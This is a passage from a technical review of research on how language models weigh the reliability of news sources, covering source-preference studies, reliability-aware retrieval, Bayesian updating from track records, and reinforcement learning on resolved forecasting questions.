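Larger and newer models were generally better at recognizing good claims and keeping correct answers, but not at telling good sources from bad ones. The researchers suggest that a model can judge a claim by reasoning about it, but needs specific knowledge to judge a news site, which it may not have learned in training. They didn't test later models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may behave differently.

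Ignoring the source didn't make the models less accurate in this test, because the researchers attributed equally false claims to reliable and unreliable sites. They did this to isolate the effect of the site's name. On the real web, where better sites make fewer mistakes, ignoring the source would lead to worse answers. The models also got each claim from a user instead of finding it themselves. Results were similar when the researchers presented the claims to two of the smaller models as web search results.

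### Misjudging sources and ignoring the judgment

A model could have low source discernment because it lacks information about which sites are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The models also applied their ratings inconsistently. They were instructed to move further for more reliable sites, but the correlation between a model's own rating and how far it moved was 0.46. With both faults, the correlation between a site's outside score and how far the model moved was 0.089, which is about three times the overall figure but still very low.

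Even the 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings affected the answers, because the model saw the claim before it rated the site. An implausible claim could have both lowered the rating and made the model change its answer less. If each site had a fixed rating and its reliability affected the answer only through that rating, the overall correlation should have been about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19. It was less than half of that, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected the claims.

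Another prompt told the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating and to give more weight to reliable sources. This improved source discernment, but it also made the models change their answers too much overall and abandon correct ones more often.

### Built-in source preferences

Models show much clearer preferences when two sources contradict each other on a subject the models know nothing about. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the names of invented sources.

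Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Repetition reversed the preference for institutions. The table shows what happened when a government agency contradicted one or two social media users.

| What the model saw against the government's table | Average change in preference | Whom the models sided with |
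|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 points | The user |
| The same table from two users, shown separately | 34 points | The users |
| One copy of the table, with both users named above it | 6 points | The government |

A second copy from the same user had almost the same effect as a second user, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Retraining one small model and telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference. Where software can find duplicates, removing them first, as Metales and colleagues did, would be simpler.

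*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found strong preferences among real sources too. The study gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order. Taking a vote among several models would therefore not cancel out a shared bias towards an outlet.

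These preferences can outweigh an article's content. For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers gave models three real articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

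Some of the preferences were sensible. When models chose between research papers, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics but only 19% of the time on computer vision. But the preferences could depend on how a source was named. One small model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle.

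Neither study tested whether the preferred sources were more accurate. A model that favors a statistics office over an anonymous account will often be right, but it is relying on reputation and would equally favor an invented agency that had never published a figure.

### Reliability-Aware RAG

Hwang and colleagues proposed a system, Reliability-Aware RAG, that estimates each source's reliability from its content and uses the estimate when combining answers.

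1. Sort the documents by source.
2. Write questions that the documents can answer, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
3. Have a language model answer each question from one source's documents at a time. If the documents don't support its answer, replace it with "I don't know".
4. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "11/2018" and "November 2018".
5. Estimate each source's reliability with the truth discovery loop from Section 5, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer.
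6. When a user asks a new question, go down the list from the most reliable source until four have given an answer, then take a weighted vote.

With *N* sources, one with an estimated reliability of *w* gets a weight of

*Nw* − 1

This is zero for a source that is right 1/*N* of the time, which is what guessing among *N* equally likely answers would achieve.

In one example, the system checked six sources for when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no date. A majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks the correct answer by 4.34 to 1.48.

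Consulting only a few sources saves a lot of computation. In a test with 1,000 artificial sources, querying all of them gave 78.0% accuracy, while stopping after four answers gave 76.8% and processed 99% less text. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources whether or not they covered the question.

A later version of the paper reports a test on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The system turned each statement into a question ("Is it true that…?") and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from the top 20 Google News results. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the correct verdicts for the politicians, and the researchers checked the X posts by hand.

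| Source | Statements | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

All three estimates are close, and they put the sources in the right order. But for the account on X, the system's verdicts on posts were only slightly more accurate than answering "true" every time, which would have been right 73.8% of the time. The overall estimate was still close because the true posts that the system rejected partly cancelled out the false ones that it accepted.

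Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on these posts to a lack of other coverage. The method can only check statements that someone else has also reported on, so it works best on famous people and worst on specialist subjects. It could also give a low score to a reporter whose exclusive story nobody else has confirmed yet. For the politicians, Google News may have returned PolitiFact's own verdicts, in which case the system was partly repeating them. PolitiFact also chooses which statements to check, so 0.165 isn't the share of all Politician A's statements that are true.

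The researchers also resampled the posts to create mixtures in which 10% to 90% were true. Estimated and actual reliability had a correlation of 0.991, but this method almost guarantees a correlation that high. Each post keeps the same verdict in every mixture, so the estimate rises steadily with the share of true posts, even if many of the verdicts are wrong.

Like other forms of truth discovery, the method can rate sources as more reliable when they copy one another's errors. It also needs regular updates, because a reliable account can start publishing falsehoods if someone hacks it.

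### Fabricated news in forecasting

Forecasting systems that read the news also need a way to distinguish reliable reports from unreliable ones. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested small open models on 500 resolved forecasting questions. Fabricated articles moved the forecasts by about 21 percentage points on average, whether the named publisher was a major news agency, an obscure website or an outlet that appeared often in the collection.

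These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026, so larger ones might take the publisher into account. But a source's good track record would be useless to a forecaster that ignores who published an article. Lu and Zhang conclude that any protection based on the source has to work outside the model.

### Scoring a source by the forecasts it improves

Resolved questions offer a direct way to measure how much a source helps an AI forecaster.

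1. Collect resolved questions, along with articles published before each forecast date.
2. Have the model forecast each question using all the articles.
3. Have it forecast again without the articles from one outlet.
4. Compare the Brier scores.

If the average score is 0.190 with the newspaper and 0.200 without it, the newspaper improved the average score by 0.010. Like contribution weighting in Section 4, the test measures how much a source adds rather than how often it is right.

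Chance can easily hide an effect of this size. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same articles, its forecasts differed by an average of 6 percentage points. If the effect of removing the newspaper has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the formula from Section 3 gives

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784 questions

Accurate news can also suggest the wrong outcome. In *ForecastGym*, a language model judged whether the available evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome. In the 310 of 574 cases where it did, the four AI forecasters had average scores between 0.120 and 0.140 (lower is better), about as good as the market's 0.137. In the 122 cases where the evidence pointed away from the outcome, their averages were between 0.387 and 0.449, compared with 0.313 for the market. If an outlet were scored on only a few questions, its score would depend heavily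 on how many had surprising outcomes.

Several studies have compared models' forecasts with and without retrieved documents for news in general. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on 287 questions. Each model forecast without documents, with an archive of news and Wikipedia pages, with screened web search, and with both sources. Retrieval improved every model's Brier score (lower is better) in every setting. The best score without documents was about 0.20, while the leading models scored between about 0.17 and 0.19 with both sources. They still misjudged evidence, for example by trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements.

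Retrieval had the opposite effect on Lu and Zhang's small models. One scored 0.159 without news and 0.250 with genuine articles. It tended to give higher probabilities when it read more articles, although only 15% of the events happened. A source's value therefore depends on the model that reads it, so a source's score measured with one model may not apply to another.

How much news helps a model's forecasts also depends on the subject. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models news, market prices, both or neither for 100 events. News improved the forecasts on average, but seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment. Models with market prices alone did almost as well as models with both, presumably because traders had already read the news. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), adding up to ten news extracts improved forecasts about finance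 and sports but worsened those about entertainment and technology.

### Overlapping coverage

Removing one outlet may change nothing if another carries the same story. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.25 with no news and 0.20 with a news agency's reports, with a newspaper that reprints them, or with both. Removing either one from the full set leaves the score at 0.20, so both could look worthless, although removing both would worsen the score by 0.05.

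*Shapley values* credit each source with the average of what it adds across every order in which the sources could arrive. The newspaper adds 0.05 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.025, as does the agency. This is a fair way to divide a payment between them, but it doesn't measure what a reader would gain by adding the newspaper, which is nothing if they already read the agency's reports and the full 0.05 if they have neither source.

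The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 20 outlets form more than a million possible combinations. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a faster way to measure how much each source contributed to an AI answer, but the method doesn't measure whether the answer proved correct. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that a step in its Shapley calculation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic for documents fetched for the same question.

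### Later information

A test on past questions also fails if the model has access to information about what happened next. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google searches limited to pages from before the forecast date. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Forecasts scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that had serious leaks (lower is better).

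Leaks of later information could badly distort a comparison between outlets. A newspaper that updates its old articles, or lists its latest headlines beside them, would appear to predict the future. It would look better than a newspaper that leaves its pages alone, even if its original reporting was worse.

Search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves don't, because those events can affect which pages a search engine returns. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The results included many articles about conflict in the Middle East, apparently because of the attack on Israel on that date in 2023.

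Wang and colleagues guarded against both kinds of leak. Their archive contains only pages captured before the forecast date, and its search ranking uses no information from after that date. A language model that saw neither the question nor the answer checked about 300,000 live web pages for later information and withheld 16% of them.

### Tests of individual outlets

No published study appears to have removed news outlets one at a time and compared the resulting Brier scores. The closest study is *Not All News Is Equal* (2026), which compared how well headlines from Reuters, Dow Jones and China News Service predicted aluminium prices. A language model classified each headline as good or bad news, and a simulated trader bought or sold accordingly. The researchers scored each outlet by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's returns by how much they vary.

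Much of the overall difference between the outlets came from which topics they covered. But on company news alone, the best outlet had a ratio of 0.27 and the worst −0.34, so the outlets may also differ in quality when they cover the same topic. The study covered one commodity, though, and trading profits don't measure whether the reports were true.

Wang and colleagues have released their archive of about 20 million dated news pages, which other researchers could use to test individual outlets. They would need more than 287 questions, though. With that many, and the standard deviation assumed above, researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.017 or more, and probably few single outlets make that much difference.

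## Whether a language model uses a track record it is shown

A model that ignores the name of a news site, as most did in Learn2Discern, may not know how reliable the site is. Researchers can rule that out by putting the source's reliability or past results in the prompt. They can then compare how much the model changes its answer with how much it should.

### How far advice should move a belief

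Suppose a question has four options and a source recommends option C. The source is right with probability *r*, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. It therefore recommends C with probability *r* if C is right, and with probability (1 − *r*)/3 if another option is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C by the ratio of these two numbers, which adds this to the log-odds:

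ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

The table shows what C's probability should become after the recommendation, for three starting beliefs.

| Source's accuracy | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds | From 10% | From 25% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 55% | 3.7 | 1.30 | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| 95% | 57 | 4.04 | 86% | 95% | 98% |

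On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so a model should ignore its advice. A source that is right 55% of the time is more than twice as accurate as guessing, though the same accuracy would be barely useful on a yes-or-no question. A source that is right 5% of the time does worse than guessing, so if it recommends option C, that is evidence against C.

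As with the log-odds weights in Section 4, the source's errors must be independent of the model's own, and an accuracy estimate from a short record needs shrinkage first.

### Models told how reliable a source is

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, with this benchmark. For each of 200 exam questions per model, the researchers picked one option to recommend, whether or not it was right. The prompt said that an independent predictor had chosen this option, and that the predictor was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose a wrong option at random. The models reasoned before answering and answered each question about 200 times, so the researchers could measure how the advice changed the odds of choosing that option.

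| Stated accuracy | Correct change in log-odds | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Both models moved towards the advice even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. When the stated accuracy was 25%, which made the advice worthless, Qwen chose the recommended option 85% of the time, compared with 49% without advice. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Qwen's response to the 95% source was almost exactly right, so Qwen would have passed a test that used only good sources.

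The models became less likely to choose an option when the prompt rejected it directly. "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds of (X) by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But the models did not treat a recommendation from a usually wrong source as similar evidence against an option.

The paper's title comes from a related test in which the prompt attributed the advice to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Advice attributed to the dog raised the log-odds by 2.40 for Qwen and 2.08 for Gemma. On the benchmark, those increases would be right for sources that are 79% and 73% accurate, respectively. Even advice attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44. When the researchers presented the professor's or the dog's advice as a web excerpt and warned the models not to rely on it, the effect fell by one to two units but stayed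 well above zero.

Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of answers per question, which limited them to very small models. Larger models make some allowance for a weak source, but often too little. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a source had reported the probability that a coin would land heads, and that 95% or 55% of its earlier reports had been accurate. If inaccurate reports carry no information, a 10-point change in the reported probability should change the model's estimate by 9.5 points for the good source and 5.5 for the weak one. The actual changes were 9.9 and 8.2 points for Qwen3-32B, 8.8 and 7.4 for Qwen3.8-27B, and 10 in both cases for Gemma-3-27B.

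### Epistemic Context Learning and the role-swap test

A prompt can also show a source's past answers and leave the model to judge how reliable the source is. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier questions with answers from other AI models, called peers. The prompt didn't include the correct answers, so the model had to work out for itself which peers had been right.

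The first experiments had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on maths and coding questions, rewarding them only for a correct final answer. The trained Qwen 2.5-3B got 86.5% of the maths questions right when it could see the peers' reasoning on the new question.

To find out whether the history had contributed, the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the test. The peer with the perfect record now gave a wrong answer, and the other peer gave the right one. A model that relied on the history would follow the wrong peer, so its accuracy should collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell only to 81.1%. On coding questions it rose, from 86.5% to 89.2%. Across both models and subjects, with and without the peers' reasoning, the change ranged from a fall of 10.8 points to a rise of 8.2. (The maths percentages fit a test of only 37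 questions, in which case the fall to 81.1% is two questions.)

Ignoring the history is reasonable if a model can check the answers itself, but these models often couldn't. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's maths accuracy fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% if it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning. A version trained to work alone got 64.9%. The models relied heavily on their peers, but mostly chose between them by how the current answers looked.

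Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task in two:

1. Show the model only the history, and have it describe how reliable each peer is and name the most trustworthy.
2. Replace the history with that description, show the new question and the peers' answers to it, and ask for a final answer.

In the first stage, the model hasn't yet seen the peers' current answers, so it can't use them to judge the peers. In training, the model gets one reward for naming the reliable peer and another for a correct final answer. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy after each kind of training.

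| Training | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Coding, answers only | Coding, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, rewarded for the answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, also rewarded for naming the peer | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, rewarded for the answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, also rewarded for naming the peer | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

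Rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer helped only when the stages were separate. In a single stage, the reward made the model worse. The researchers attribute this to the model guessing which peer was reliable from clues in the current answers.

Peers that are always right or always wrong make this task easy. The model needs to grade only one past answer correctly to identify the good peer, and copying that peer gives a perfect score. Real sources are harder to tell apart. If one is right 80% of the time and another 55%, then after five questions the better one will be ahead only 71% of the time, tied 18% of the time, and behind 11% of the time.

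The researchers also tested eight models with four peers, using 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam. They trained the two smallest models and only prompted the others. In one version, one peer was always right and three were always wrong. The models averaged 80.7% when they saw only the peers' current answers, and 88.5% with the history and the two-stage method. In a more realistic version, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones that made their own mistakes, and the average rose only from 78.3% to 81.8%. The researchers didn't test the larger models with the history and the new question in a single prompt, so it's unclear whether those models needed two stages.

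After the remedy, swapping the roles greatly reduced accuracy, which confirms that the models were using the history. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, while GPT-5-mini fell only from 87.8% to 78.9%. On GPQA, a harder science test, when every peer was wrong, Gemini scored 72.5% without the history and 35.0% with the two-stage method. Adding the model's own separate attempt at the question raised the two-stage score to 55.0%. A model that has learned to rely on a source with a good record therefore needs some protection for when that source is wrong.

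### Belief and the weight of evidence

A source that has been right 8 times out of 10 has the same hit rate as one that has been right 80 times out of 100. If each gets only 3 of its next 10 claims right, its estimated hit rate should fall to about 55% for the first source and 75% for the second. A model that has kept only the hit rate, without the number of claims, can't tell the two sources apart and so can't update them differently.

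Li and colleagues tested this with coin tosses, where the arithmetic is the same. They showed a model some tosses, added new ones, and measured how much the final estimate depended on each set. If the estimate changes by *a* for each unit change in the old share of heads and by *S* for each unit change in the new share, and there are *m* new tosses, then the old evidence has a weight of

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

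This weight is the number of new tosses that would influence the model as much as the old evidence does. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then 16 more, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, so the weight is 64.

The researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed all 64 tosses in order, and others gave only the totals. The models answered without reasoning first. Across models and two wordings of the question, the models gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed, and 9 to 151 when only the totals were given. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording alone could change the weight a lot. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave the totals the weight of 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next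 toss.

Two prompts that produce the same estimate could therefore produce different estimates later. In five of the six models that the researchers ran themselves, when a list and a set of totals had led to nearly the same estimate, the same 16 new tosses moved the estimates apart. One estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other, and which one moved further depended on the model.

Reasoning before answering largely fixed the problem. With reasoning, 64 tosses counted as 63 for Qwen3.8-27B when shown as a list and 67 when shown as totals, compared with 28 and 107 without it. The model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer. Its remaining mistakes were mostly in counting. Across three models, the answer matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases after a list and 94% to 99% after totals. Reading a list also took more than twice as many tokens as reading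 totals.

Three leading commercial models did better than most of the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 66 tosses, whether they were shown as a list or as totals, though Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave the list the weight of about 70 tosses and the totals the weight of 39 to 49. Li and colleagues didn't test records of sources, but similar errors are likely because a list of hits and misses has the same structure as a list of heads and tails.

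### Whether a record carries over to other claims

Another question is how far a model extends a track record to other kinds of claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tested this with an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. The prompt showed 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated claims from 0 to 100, and the table shows how much higher the ratings were when the better forecaster made the claim.

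| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

For new river forecasts, the two records imply reliabilities of 86% and 50% under a uniform prior, so the gap should be about 36 points if both outcomes start out equally likely. Sonnet and Qwen came close to that, while the gaps for GPT-5 and Llama were only about half as large. Asking the models which forecaster they would consult would not have revealed this difference, because all six chose the better one at least 96% of the time.

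The other two columns concern natural and spiritual explanations of the same local events, such as one claim that blamed a summer fever on goat pens and another that blamed it on spirits from a burial ground. Five models applied the river record to natural causes, but none applied it much to spiritual ones. The models gave spiritual claims almost no chance to begin with, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the better forecaster's word would raise a 5% claim to 25% if the river record applied in full. When the prompt described a world in which spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen.

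The correct amount of transfer is hard to determine, because nobody knows how accurately river forecasters diagnose fevers. The experiment shows only that models apply a track record to some topics and not others, and that the range of topics differs between models. Llama didn't apply the record even to other natural facts about the same river.

What a source says about its methods can also affect how much a model trusts it. When the better forecaster said his forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a measuring post, his advantage on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points in every model, even though his record was the same.

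### In the prompt or outside the model

For a system that has numerical records, this evidence favours calculating the weights outside the model. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, so that is an inference from the errors models make when they handle the numbers themselves. The work could be divided like this:

1. Ask the model how likely each answer is before it sees what any source says.
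2. Have it read the documents and record which answer each source gives and what kind of claim it is.
3. Have an ordinary program look up each source's record for that kind of claim, shrink the estimate, remove copies and update the probabilities.

Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% for four options, and a source with 70% reliability recommends the second. The program multiplies that option's probability by 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7 and rescales the four numbers so they add up to 100%. The second option rises to 75% and the first falls to 18%. The accuracy of the result depends on the starting probabilities, so the program should also correct the model's calibration if its past answers allow it.

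Unlike a program, a model that reads the documents might detect that a reliable newspaper has misread a table, or that an unreliable blogger was present at the event, so some developers will want to put the track record in the prompt. They should give totals for each kind of claim instead of a long list or a bare percentage, and have the model write out the calculation before it answers.

Either approach needs a test that changes the record while keeping the source's name and the claim the same. The test should measure:

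- how far the answer moves for sources below chance, at chance and well above it, compared with the Bayesian benchmark
- whether a longer record with the same hit rate makes the estimate of a source's reliability harder to shift when new results arrive
- how much of the record's effect remains when the claim is of a different kind
- the Brier score on new questions, compared with equal weights and with records shuffled among the sources

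If shuffling the records doesn't worsen the score, the system isn't getting anything useful from them. The sources in the test should also be wrong about as often as real sources are. When a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees with an independent one that is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the better source is right in 77% of cases. A system that follows the better source will be wrong in the other 23%, and a test made up only of role swaps would count that sensible choice as a failure every time.

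## Training models on how events turned out

A developer can put a track record in a prompt only if someone has already scored the source. Another approach is to train the model on thousands of resolved questions and let it learn for itself which sources to trust. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that was rewarded, and here the reward depends on how events turned out.

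### The training loop

1. Take a question with a date, such as whether a ceasefire will last thirty days.
2. Collect documents published before the forecast date.
3. Have the model read them, reason and give a probability. Do this several times, so that the attempts differ.
4. Look up the outcome and give each attempt a reward.
5. Adjust the model to make the attempts that beat the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

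The usual reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, −(*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model's four attempts give probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% that a ceasefire will hold. If it holds, their rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.25. The first two are above the average of −0.135, so training favours them. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that with a strictly proper score, no strategy has a better expected reward than reporting the probability that the dated documents justify.

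If a model's predictions tend to score better when they follow a newspaper than when they follow a broadcaster, training should gradually make the model follow the newspaper, even though nobody labels the outlets as reliable or unreliable.

### One outcome, many documents

The training signal is weak because a single outcome is the only feedback on how the model used everything it read. An attempt that ignores the best of ten articles but predicts correctly by luck gets the same reward as one that weighs all ten correctly. Training also favours the worse source whenever the newspaper is wrong and the broadcaster is right, which happens in 23% of their disagreements in the last section's example.

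*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. With a Brier reward, it learns nothing if every attempt gives the same probability.

A rough calculation shows how many outcomes a model might need. Suppose that giving one outlet its proper weight would move a forecast from 60% to the correct 65%. This improves the expected score by 0.05² = 0.0025, while the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.048. By the formula from Section 3, detecting it reliably takes

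((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.048 / 0.0025)² ≈ 2,900 questions

and the outlet has to matter in all of them. Extra attempts at the same question don't help much, because they share its outcome. A model could learn faster about features that many sources share, such as whether a report quotes an official document.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) improved search agents on questions with known answers by also rewarding intermediate retrieval steps. In forecasting, someone would first have to decide which documents deserved credit, which is the judgment the model was supposed to learn from the outcomes.

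### Training with documents chosen in advance

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 more that a program generated. A search service supplied news headlines from before each forecast date. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns.

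| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training by a second method | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the market.

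Removing a division from the fifth step of the loop made a large difference to calibration. The standard method divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one attempt says 90% while another says 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.01 lower. After the division, its advantage is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training pushes the model towards false certainty. With the division, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

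Polymarket has too few questions for very large training runs. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated theirs automatically from 248,321 news articles:

1. A language model wrote up to three questions about each article, with a resolution rule and a short answer taken from the text. One example asked for the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, ahead of a parliamentary vote in July 2025.
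2. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, and kept the best one per article.
3. The second model rewrote any question that gave away its answer, and a text search removed the ones it had missed.

The remaining 52,183 questions form a collection called OpenForesight. Another model answered 95% of them correctly when it could read the source article, so most were sound.

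The answers were names and places, so the model had to give its best guess and a probability *q* that the guess was right. The Brier reward was 2*q* − *q*² for a right guess and −*q*² for a wrong one. On hard questions, guessing scored barely more than not answering. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with *q* = 0.05, scores 0.0025 on average, and answering "Unknown" with *q* = 0 scores 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding 1 point for every right answer cut that to about 4% and improved accuracy. Rewarding only right answers, without the Brier reward, made the model's probabilities very poorly calibrated.

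In a trial with 20,000 of these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 19.3% to 22.4% correct. Its Brier score, for which higher is better here, rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The final model, trained on the whole collection and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, got a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions, though it was right less often. It was also better calibrated on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

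For each training question, the model read zero to five passages, which a program had picked from 60 outlets by similarity to the question. If all the outlets had appeared equally often, each would have supplied about 2,200 passages. That is fewer than the 2,900 questions in the calculation above, and probably too few for the model to learn even one modest fact about an outlet, let alone how its reliability varies by subject.

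In both studies, someone or something other than the model chose the documents, so a model trained this way can learn how to weigh documents but not where to look for them.

### Training models that search for themselves

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models run their own Google searches during training. Each evening the system collected 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas would reach a certain temperature. The models searched at least once and gave a probability. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models, adjusting both their search queries and their reasoning.

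The system couldn't find an answer in time for about 36% of the questions and discarded them, which left roughly 2,600 outcomes from eight days of training. The researchers tested each day's version of three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 500 questions. All three improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

The models could also find betting odds on Polymarket and similar sites, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how much the models relied on those odds. Learning to look up the odds is sensible, and in a narrow sense it is learning to trust a source. But a model could improve a lot this way without learning anything about which newspapers to believe.

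*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a larger, 35-billion-parameter model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The model searched the web, with filters to hide anything published after the forecast date. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that the model learned to be disciplined about evidence, but it may also have found little in its searches that improved its score.

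The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is far too small to show that either model is better, and on the usual scale both scores are slightly worse than always predicting 50%.

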